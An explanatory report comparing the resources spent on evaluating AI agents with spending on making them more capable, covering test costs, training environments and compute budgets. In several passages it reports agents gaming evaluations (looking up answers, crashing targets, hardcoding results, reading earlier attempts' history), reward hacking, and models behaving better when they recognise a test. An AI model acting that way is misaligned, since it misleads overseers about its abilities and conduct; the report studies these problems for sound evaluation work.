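# Resources for evaluating AI agents, compared with resources for making them more capable

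## What evaluating an AI agent involves, and how spending on it can be compared

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a terminal or other software, and chooses each step based on the last result. A system that searches for flights, fills in the booking form and pays is an agent, but a chatbot that only quotes the price of a flight is not. An evaluation of an agent is a planned test of what the system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can prevent it from doing. Capability work is the research, data, computing and staff that go into making AI systems able to do more. Companies and governments now base decisions about releasing AI systems partly on evaluations, and some evaluators have argued since 2024 that the tests get too few resources to support those decisions.

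The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an expert workshop at the Brookings Institution, recommends treating agency as a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 products, uses a working definition with four requirements. An agent must do most of a task without continuous input from the user, and must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice means making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must also be able to both read and change things on a computer, and cope with new and loosely specified tasks.

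These properties make agents difficult to test. An evaluator can test a question-answering model with a list of questions and an answer key, but an agent needs an environment to act in. Its early mistakes carry over into later steps, and it may take a different route on every attempt. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a testing guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agent evaluations and refers readers elsewhere for the extra problems they raise.

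### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent could break into a company's web server. The evaluator starts by writing a threat model, which describes the steps that could lead to the harm, and choosing which step to test. The main resource here is domain experts, in this case people who break into servers professionally, because the choice depends on knowing which step stops most attackers. In 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy asked grant applicants to build tests around such bottlenecks, and preferred tests of cyberattack to tests of general coding skill. It wanted the tests to have construct validity, meaning that agents with high scores should also perform well at the real task.

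Engineers then build the computer environment in which the agent acts, including its tools, files and scoring program. For the web server, this could be a target machine with a known flaw, an attacking machine with a terminal, and a program that looks for signs of a successful attack. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a reference solution to prove that each task is solvable. Every attempt should also start from a clean copy of the environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic's staff had seen the company's model Claude gain an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

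This step mostly takes engineering time. A small research team can spend several months of full-time work on one suite of good tests, according to *The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for dangerous abilities. Apollo gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. Evaluators used it widely before a significant number of the problems were found to be ambiguous or impossible. To fix it, many skilled software engineers had to check problems by hand.

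A success rate of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. A human baseline provides this comparison by measuring how long skilled people take or how often they succeed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR uses their times to express a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Baselines cost more for longer tasks, since one attempt at an eight-hour task takes a specialist a full working day. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others (METR, 2026).

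The model also needs a scaffold, the software that turns it into an agent by supplying tools, memory and instructions. A poorly designed scaffold gives a capable model a low score. In an early protocol, METR (2024) warned that an evaluator can easily get a misleading result without "elicitation", the effort to bring out a model's best performance. In a companion guide, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do enough of it within a month. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in reproducing published research. A researcher then found unclear tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After these problems were fixed and the scaffold was replaced with a less restrictive one, the same model scored 95%.

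Elicitation takes engineering time and access to the model. To learn what a model could do for an attacker, an evaluator may want a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or permission to train the model further. Only the developer can provide either before release.

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time, so evaluators run many rollouts, each a complete attempt at one task. If the agent succeeds on a fraction p of independent rollouts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k about 42%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker who can try a server repeatedly and needs only one success, while pass^k matters to a customer who needs an agent to get every booking right.

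The computing bill for an evaluation is the number of tasks times the rollouts per task times the price of a rollout. The standard error of a success rate p measured over n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, ten rollouts of a task leave an error of about 16 percentage points and forty leave about 8, so halving the error quadruples the bill. The price of a rollout depends on test-time compute, which is the computing an agent uses while it works. Agents often score higher with more of it, so Tabassi and colleagues regard a score without its cost as an incomplete basis for decisions.

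Someone then has to read the logs, the full records of what the agent did. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search through old logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It counts a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it. Some agents had looked up answers on the internet, and others had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. In at least 4.8% of logs from CAISI's internal set of server-attack tasks, the agent achieved a false success by crashing the target instead of exploiting the intended flaw. For two public benchmarks, the lower bounds were between 0.1% and 0.3% for each type of cheating.

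AI tools can do part of the log reading, but careful reading still takes staff time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from several countries tested two models as agents and used two others to judge the agents' behaviour. The judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts as they worked, which may have lowered these rates.

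The last step is interpreting the results, which mainly requires experienced researchers. A failure may come from a weak agent, a weak scaffold or a broken task. When a leading model fails all of a hundred rollouts, Anthropic suspects that the task is broken. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance. Even with sound data, Apollo Research found it hard to turn its results on OpenAI's o1-preview model into concrete recommendations, partly because research on clear thresholds for alarm was still at an early stage.

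Outsiders can estimate the computing cost of an evaluation more easily than its other costs. But Apollo says that running evaluations is often only a small fraction, for example 10%, of their total effort and cost. Comparing computing costs alone would therefore leave out most of the effort and money that evaluation takes.

### Three kinds of evaluation and who pays for them

Developers test product performance because it helps them build better products. Anthropic has dedicated teams for the testing infrastructure, while its product teams and domain experts write most of the tasks. Researchers can then optimise for the resulting scores. The money comes out of product development, and an accountant could reasonably count it as either evaluation or capability work. That choice could greatly change the apparent size of the evaluation budget.

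Tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at automating AI research, benefit the developer less, since a bad result can delay a launch. Developers pay for some of these tests under their own safety policies, governments fund others through their institutes, and grants support outside groups. Apollo argued in 2024 that there was little incentive to pay because most of the work was done under voluntary commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, competition also discourages testing, because a company that delays a release for further tests risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

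Propensity evaluations examine what an agent tends to do unasked, for instance whether it deceives its user or exceeds its instructions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that safety assessments have historically concentrated on capability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, lists propensity among the new areas METR was still exploring. The main obstacle is that models typically recognise a test and behave better during it. METR considered building highly realistic simulations to prevent this, but did not know whether that would be feasible. If it is feasible, propensity tests will presumably need more engineering per task than capability tests do.

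Developers of commercial agents publish little about their safety testing. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only 4 of the 30 products they studied, and no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. These counts measure disclosure, and a developer may test thoroughly without publishing anything.

### The "evals gap" and the Open Philanthropy request

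The complaint that evaluation is under-resourced got a name in November 2024, when Apollo Research described an "evals gap" between the tests needed for rigorous safety statements and the tests that exist. Apollo observed that developers' safety policies and laws such as the EU's AI Act tie expensive decisions to test results, but that some of the necessary tests were missing. Anthropic was still defining the thresholds for a higher tier of safeguards in its policy, and the EU had not specified which "high impact capabilities" evaluators should look for. Existing tests covered few of the ways in which a given harm could arise, so they worked only as spot checks. Evaluators also could not quantify how hard they had tried to elicit a model's capabilities, so they could not put an upper bound on what other people might get it to do.

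Apollo expected the gap to widen because models that can do more things need more tests, and testing agents takes longer and more intricate ones. Developers also have more reason to contest results once those results start to delay billion-dollar launches. Apollo wanted funders to pay for building tests and researching testing methods, as well as for running tests, and wanted stronger market incentives for the work.

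The essay rests more on experience than on data. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion, since evaluations are its business. It based its account of poor coverage on conversations in the field, which it acknowledges were not systematic interviews. The essay gives no totals for spending on evaluation or on capability work, but it does support the claim that the tests of 2024 were too few and too slow to build for the decisions that depended on them.

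Open Philanthropy reached a similar diagnosis in its request for proposals, which invited applications until April 2025. It expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, each over six months to two years, for work on three problems:

- Benchmarks were too easy or too narrow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, leading models had scored under 2% at its release, and OpenAI soon reported 25% for its o3 model. Open Philanthropy wanted agent tasks that take world-class experts days.
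- The science was immature. Evaluators could measure a model on the day but could not predict how much better it would become with a new scaffold, further training or more computing.
- Outside evaluators had too little time and access, and tighter security at the developers would make access harder still.

The request also contains evidence that funding can help solve the problem. An earlier Open Philanthropy call for proposals, in November 2023, funded agent benchmarks, and by early 2025 evaluators had used several of them to test leading models before release.

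### Four questions about the size of the budget

The claim that evaluation is under-resourced could answer any of four questions. Let E be a year's spending on evaluation, C a year's spending on capability work, and N the evaluation spending that the decisions at stake require.

- Is E smaller than C?
- Is E growing more slowly than C?
- Is E smaller than N?
- Would more money improve the tests, or is something else in short supply?

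E is almost certainly smaller than C. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and talent. Dividing Open Philanthropy's $5 million by that figure would not give a fair ratio, because the $5 million is the upper end of one funder's grants for a single project, while the larger figure is a developer's total spending on a model. A fair ratio would cover the same period, organisations and types of cost on both sides.

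The report estimates that development costs for leading models have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, costs would grow about 43-fold in three years. An evaluation budget that doubled every year would grow 8-fold over the same period, so its ratio to development costs would fall to less than a fifth of what it was.

Neither comparison shows whether E is smaller than N, because inspection normally costs less than production. An auditor does not have to run the company, and a safety laboratory can crash a few cars to test a design that took years to develop. Evaluators likewise do not have to train the model again, and they can use one environment to test many models from many developers. E could be a hundredth of C and still be enough. The analogy is weaker where tests quickly stop being useful, as they do when models improve. If Apollo's argument is right, N also rises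 as models become more capable, though Apollo did not estimate how fast.

N also depends on the other protections in place. Apollo Research cautions in *Our Current Policy Positions* that evaluations alone are insufficient to assure the safety of an AI system, and calls for "defence in depth", several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. A developer that monitors its agents closely and limits their access can tolerate a rougher test than one that relies on testing alone. No testing budget would be large enough for the second developer, because tests before release cannot anticipate every way an agent might fail.

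Money is the scarce input for some steps of an evaluation but not others. In 2024 Apollo held that more resources, people and time could solve all the problems it had listed. Money buys computing at once, and engineering after some delay. Skilled people are harder to find. In early 2026 METR described itself as "investing heavily in hiring", which suggests that it had funds and wanted staff. Evaluators need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model, however much they can pay, and a larger budget does not by itself produce a method for testing a model that recognises when it is being tested. Outside evaluators also need income for as long as the agents stay in use, and Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can provide it.

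## Training environments: what developers spend on making agents more capable

An environment built to test an agent can usually also train one, and developers buy most environments for training. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. An employee of one company that sells environments told them it gets perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarking. That is one employee's guess, and it covers requests rather than spending.

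### How an environment trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Suppose a developer wants an agent to summarise a file of sales data as a table of revenue by region. The environment is a working copy of a spreadsheet program with the file in it. The task consists of a written instruction and a grader, usually a program, which compares the agent's table with a reference solution. The agent attempts the task many times, and the grader scores each attempt, called a rollout. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in the successful rollouts more likely.

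Some algorithms compare rollouts of the same task with one another. In a simplified version, each rollout's weight in the update is its score minus the group's average. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and 4 of 64 rollouts succeed, the average is 0.0625, so each success has a weight of +0.9375 and each failure −0.0625. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

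Developers therefore want tasks that the agent sometimes solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the agent solves it about 70% of the time.

Developers need harder tasks as models improve because the old ones stop being useful. Jerry Wu runs Halluminate, a nine-person company that sells environments for financial work. He told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that the complexity of its environments has to double about every six to eight months. At that rate, complexity would grow 8- to 16-fold in two years. Wu profits from this demand, but the training method gives developers a reason to keep buying new environments.

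### Who builds environments, and at what price

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge also sell environments, and can staff a large project quickly because they already have experts under contract. Developers build some environments themselves, which avoids paying the seller's margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

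Software engineers build the copy of the program, while accountants, doctors or lawyers write the tasks and the grading rules. Coding tasks are easier to produce in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 code changes in public projects. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks, more than ten times the number in SWE-bench.

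Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The website price is from Kourabi and Patel, and the computing cost is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells environments.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
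| Contract with a seller | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| Computing used to train on one task | about $2,400 |

A badly made $200 task can therefore waste twelve times its price in computing, so developers have good reason to pay for quality, but they still struggle to get it. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task. The agent may search for the solution online, or look up a later version of the software project that already contains the fix. One founder said that a grader needs "many many iterations" before it resists this. A researcher at a developer complained of website copies that were too buggy to use for training. Another founder said that experts were easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work was hard.

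CAISI found similar cheating in its own test logs, and SWE-bench needed similar repairs by hand. If developers with large budgets still have these problems, a larger evaluation budget probably would not remove them quickly, though it would pay for more rounds of checking.

### The $1 billion figure

The best-known figure for this market comes from the technology news outlet The Information. According to Barber and Denain, it reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Companies often don't spend the amounts they discuss, but others repeated the claim in firmer terms. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), for example, called it a reported plan to allocate the money.

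Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. It put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. That growth would bring annual spending to between $30 million and nearly $500 million. Wing, an investment firm, does not explain how it arrived at the estimate. It has invested in Bespoke Labs, a company that builds environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), so it has little reason to understate how much developers spend on them. This makes the low figure more credible.

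Contract sizes allow a rough check of these estimates. Kourabi and Patel believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies. Twelve contracts at $1 million a quarter would total $48 million a year, which fits Wing's estimate. Spending $1 billion in a year would mean paying each of the twelve companies about $21 million a quarter.

Few sellers were that large in early 2026. The Information reported in April, citing one unnamed source, that a seller called Fleet had grown from $1 million to more than $60 million in annualised revenue since late 2025. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it had taken in about $15 million that quarter from all its customers. By October, Halluminate claimed mid-eight-figure annualised revenue and said that four of the five largest closed-source US developers were its customers.

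These figures make it unlikely that Anthropic paid outside sellers $1 billion for environments in the year to September 2026. A sum in the low hundreds of millions fits the figures better. That sum excludes the cost of environments built by Anthropic's own staff, for which there is no public figure.

The larger sums in news reports usually cover more than environments. The Information saw documents showing that Mercor, which sells experts' work for training and evaluation in general, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of AI models. *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR* (Butcher, 2026) reports that OOAK, a French company, reached $100 million in annualised revenue by selling "real-world training data", which may or may not include environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*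 (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that six Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data companies, and notes that nobody has estimated how much of that goes to environments.

That share has probably risen. A product head at Scale AI, another large data company, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

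### Computing and capital spending

Developers spend far more on computing than on environments. The best public breakdown comes from Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at most $640 million went to free use of Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, spending on those uses was about $1.2 billion.

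If Anthropic had spent the full $1 billion on environments evenly over a year, six months' spending would have been about a twelfth of that $5.93 billion. Total spending on computing has grown further since, and Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The public figures for OpenAI's training costs are forecasts. In 2025, the company expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. A later forecast, also reported by The Decoder, put its training costs at nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade.

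Anthropic's $5.93 billion includes computing for safety research, evaluations and employees' everyday use of Claude, so not all of it is capability work. Anthropic runs all of this on shared machines and does not disclose how it divides them between training and research. A comparison of a public evaluation budget with the $5.93 billion would therefore have some evaluation spending on both sides.

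Capital spending by the largest technology companies is a less direct measure of spending on agents. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year before, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Much of this money pays for data centres that serve customers. Some of those data centres supply Anthropic, which has large purchase commitments to Amazon and Google, so adding the $230 billion to Anthropic's computing bill would count some of the same machines twice. The total shows how fast the industry is expanding, but it is little help in estimating how a developer divides its resources between building agents and testing them.

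### What developers disclose about their own testing

Anthropic divides its main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. It does not report evaluation separately, and most of that spending presumably falls under research and development, together with capability work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), but that figure does not show how many of them test agents.

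The 2025 AI Agent Index found published safety tests for only 4 of 30 products. It did not measure spending, so this count can't be used to estimate developers' safety budgets. But for most of these products, customers and regulators have no published agent tests to help them judge whether the developer did enough.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team would work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20%.

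The pledge was for alignment research, which only partly overlaps with evaluation. It was also smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI tied it to the computing it had in 2023. By You's estimate, OpenAI's computing spending grows about threefold a year. If its computing had grown at that rate, it would have been 27 times as large after three years, and the promised 20% of 2023 computing would have been less than 1% of the new total. A pledge of 20% of each year's computing would have kept its share, provided that someone outside the company could check it.

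### One environment for training and testing

Even a developer that wanted to publish its evaluation budget would have to decide how to count shared environments. Suppose it pays $300,000 for a copy of an office program. It then buys 300 training tasks and 30 test tasks at $1,000 each, and keeps the two sets apart. The cost of evaluation depends on how an accountant treats the program:

- $30,000, if the developer would have bought the program for training anyway and only the test tasks count.
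- About $57,000, if testing also bears a share of the program in proportion to its tasks.
- $330,000, if the figure is what an outside evaluator would have to pay to build the same test alone.

All three are defensible, and the largest is eleven times the smallest. Two developers could do identical testing and publish very different budgets.

This overlap supports the argument that evaluation is better funded than it looks. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Brendan Foody, the head of Mercor, describes environments as places where models both practise work and have it measured. Halluminate also builds tests, and in August 2026 it published a benchmark of 88 tasks on checking a company before buying it. Professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks using anonymised records of real transactions. The best of seven leading models averaged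 51%. Agents left out required changes or relied on instructions that later messages had replaced. An evaluator would have had to spend months building a test like this to find out whether agents can do long office tasks.

The argument is much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities. Demand is strongest for coding and office work, and testing how an agent handles company purchases reveals little about whether it would attack a server. Some safety tests also need harder tasks than training does. A model learns nothing from a task it fails in every rollout, so a developer has reason to drop the task, but an evaluator would want to keep it because the first success could signal a dangerous ability. Outside evaluators also get little use from the environments developers buy, because most sellers keep them private and supply them under exclusive contracts. The hidden funding mostly helps developers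 test how useful their own products are.

Others conclude from the overlap that funding evaluations also funds capability work. Halluminate tests models to find their weaknesses, then builds training environments that target them. Prime Intellect, which runs an open collection of environments, has offered rewards for new ones, including some based on well-known benchmarks. The same people can build both evaluations and training environments, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best task writers were probably those who had made benchmarks that people use. A grant that helps someone become good at building benchmarks may therefore also prepare them to work for a developer.

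How much this helps developers depends on what the evaluator releases. A developer that gets 100 office tasks free saves at most $200,000 at the usual prices, which is trivial compared with the billions spent on research computing. A new kind of task could be worth more, because it might reveal a weakness the developer had not thought to train away. If the evaluator publishes only scores, the developer learns that the weakness exists but still has to build the training tasks itself. The concern is most serious for skills that are both dangerous and profitable, such as finding software flaws, where a good public test can also be good training material.

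Training on a test also makes its score hard to interpret. Suppose an agent solves half of a 100-task test. The developer trains it on 50 of those tasks, after which it solves 95% of them and 55% of the rest. Its score rises from 50% to 75%, although it would solve only about 55% of new tasks of the same kind. The gap depends on how well the training carries over to new tasks. Scale AI's product head told Kantrowitz that some carries over but that there are "fundamental limitations". The inflated score could cause a false alarm on a test of dangerous abilities, or false reassurance on a test of whether an agent behaves well, since the agent may have learned to behave only in situations that resemble the test.

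Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tasks out of training, as in the example of the office program. But an agent that has practised for thousands of rollouts in one copy of a program has learned its menus and quirks, and may do worse in a program it has never seen. To measure performance in unfamiliar settings, an evaluator needs an environment that no developer has trained on. The evaluator has to keep that environment private and replace it if it leaks, and this privacy makes the test harder for other researchers to check. Running the test on a developer's servers can expose the tasks to the developer, so the evaluator may also need separate servers or a binding promise that nobody will train on the logs.

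## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what testing agents costs a university group

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ranks agents on public benchmarks instead of private environments. A team at Princeton University runs it with researchers from other institutions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 rollouts of 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The computing cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 a rollout. At the prices developers usually pay, the same money would buy between 20 and 200 training tasks.

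The $40,000 doesn't include the researchers' time, and the paper has 31 authors. Connecting one benchmark could take a week, because each came with its own software. The group wrote a common program, called a harness, that starts the agent, records every call to the model and computes the score, which cut the setup to hours. It also wrote software to run hundreds of virtual machines at once, since running the tasks one after another could take weeks. The group had more work to do when one provider swapped in a new version of a model under the same name, and when OpenAI removed a feature that many scaffolds relied on. A bug in a logging tool took months to fix.

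The group surveyed 30 benchmarks, including some in cybersecurity. It left the cybersecurity benchmarks out of HAL because they were hard to connect to the harness, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. HAL therefore has no scores for cybersecurity, one of the abilities that safety evaluators worry about most.

Money limited the testing too. The group ran most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark only once. It skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, because it expected those runs to cost about $20,000, half the cost of all its other runs combined. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers, and larger tests needed special approval. Princeton University's *HAL* website lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt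 Sciences and several Princeton institutes as funders, and thanks OpenAI and Google for free credits to run their models. These credits leave the group partly dependent on companies whose models it ranks.

### What the logs showed

The group kept the full logs, about 2.5 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). It searched some of the logs with Docent, which uses a language model to find behaviour the researcher describes. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In a simulation of airline customer service, agents paid for flights with the wrong card, and one refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Web benchmarks typically give zero both to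 an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card number.

On three benchmarks, the agent met a problem with the test setup, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in 40% to 56% of failed tasks. On AssistantBench, these problems appeared in 56% of failures and only 2% of successes, so some of the low scores probably reflect the setup more than the agent. The group would have had to replay each rollout from the point of failure to find out how many of these tasks the agents would otherwise have solved, and it lacked the computing budget to do so.

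The most serious problem the group found was in TAU-bench, the source of the airline tasks. Its official scaffold shows the agent worked examples, and some of these were tasks from the test itself. The group had spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold before it found the overlap by searching the logs, and it discarded the results. The loss was small, but without the search the group might have published inflated scores.

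Docent's flags are fairly trustworthy. Researchers checked 31 to 49 flagged logs by hand on each of three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases Docent missed, so there may be more shortcuts and errors than they reported.

### Why agent tests cost more than question-and-answer tests

In a question-and-answer test, the model usually reads each question once. An agent calls the model at every step, and the model typically rereads everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 30-step rollout makes the model read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 30,000 = 465,000 tokens. HAL's rollouts averaged about 115,000. Providers charge by the token, often with a discount for text the model has just read, and their prices vary widely. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

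In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation practice, collected the costs of running many benchmarks in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The table gives the cost of running one model or agent through each full benchmark once.

| Test | Content | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | question sets, no agent | $85 to $10,926 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
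| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web-browsing tasks | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | 165 general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Agent tests are expensive per task, unlike HELM, which was expensive because it was huge. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026), who also co-wrote the HAL paper, calculates that one SWE-bench task on HAL cost a median of $3.26 and as much as $32. Ndzomga puts the fees for 242 HAL runs at about $46,000.

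Grading can also be expensive. On PaperBench, one attempt by OpenAI's o1 model to replicate a paper costs about $400, and a small model grades it for $66. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 a paper, twice as much as the attempt. Because many groups can't afford the full test, OpenAI, which made PaperBench, also offers a version that doesn't run the agent's code and costs less than half as much.

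More expensive agents are not reliably more accurate. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and solved 42%. Each score has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the two agents were about equally accurate, although one cost about nine times as much. This comparison does not isolate the scaffold's effect, because the models also differ. Claude models generally did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's with SeeAct, so using one scaffold for every model to save money would put some models at a disadvantage. Testing each model with each scaffold is fairer but multiplies the cost.

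### Testing on fewer tasks

Researchers have found ways to run question-and-answer tests with much less computing. One team estimated scores on MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 questions, from 100 of them with an error of about 2%. Another cut the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. This works because many questions are redundant, so a small number captures most of the difference between two models.

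An agent benchmark has far fewer tasks to cut, so one with 50 tasks can't be shortened a hundredfold. The tasks also overlap less. Ndzomga measured how well agents' performance on one task correlated with their performance on another, and found averages between 0.03 and 0.30 on eight benchmarks. A shortened benchmark also has to work for future scaffolds, which may change which tasks are hard for an agent.

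Ndzomga's solution is to keep only tasks of middling difficulty. A task that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, doesn't help to rank them. In a standard model from educational testing, a task's information about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent passes. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.21 when p is 0.3 or 0.7, and zero when p is 0 or 1. Ndzomga kept the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks across seven benchmarks. This should cut the cost of testing by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3, which the Hugging Face article rounds to between 2 and 3.5. The filter can be used only after someone has run five to ten agents on the full benchmark.

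The shortened tests rank agents well but predict their scores on the full test much less reliably. For scaffolds that weren't used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. R², a measure of how well the predicted scores fit the actual ones, fell from 0.90 in the easiest check to 0.54 in the hardest.

A company can use such a test with some confidence to choose the better of two agents. Safety evaluators can make the least use of these savings, though they may need them as much as anyone. To decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, they need its absolute score, and Ndzomga advises against using the method for that purpose. The filter also removes the hardest tasks, which must stay in a safety test.

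### Repeating old tasks or building new ones

With a fixed budget for rollouts, an evaluator can run the same tasks several times or run more tasks once. Suppose the n tasks in a test are a random sample of the kind of work that matters, and the agent attempts each task k times. Let p be its chance of success on a given task, which varies from task to task. The variance of its average score is then

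Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk).

The first term exists because a different sample of tasks might have been easier or harder. The second comes from chance differences between runs of the same task. Adding new tasks reduces both terms, but repeating the same tasks reduces only the second.

With 50 tasks, an average score of 0.5 and the two terms equal at k = 1, each term is 0.125/50 = 0.0025, and the standard error is √0.005, or 7.1 percentage points. Running each task eight times cuts the second term to about 0.0003 and the standard error to 5.3 points. No number of repeats could bring it below 5. If the evaluator used the same 400 rollouts on 400 different tasks, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

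At the median SWE-bench price of $3.26, both options cost about $1,300 to run. But the new tasks must be built first, and 350 of them would cost $70,000 to $700,000 at the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each. An evaluator who tests one model would probably settle for repeats. If evaluators tested 100 models on the new tasks before the tasks became too easy, the building cost would fall to between $700 and $7,000 a model, and new tasks would be much more attractive. Repeats are also more useful when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores.

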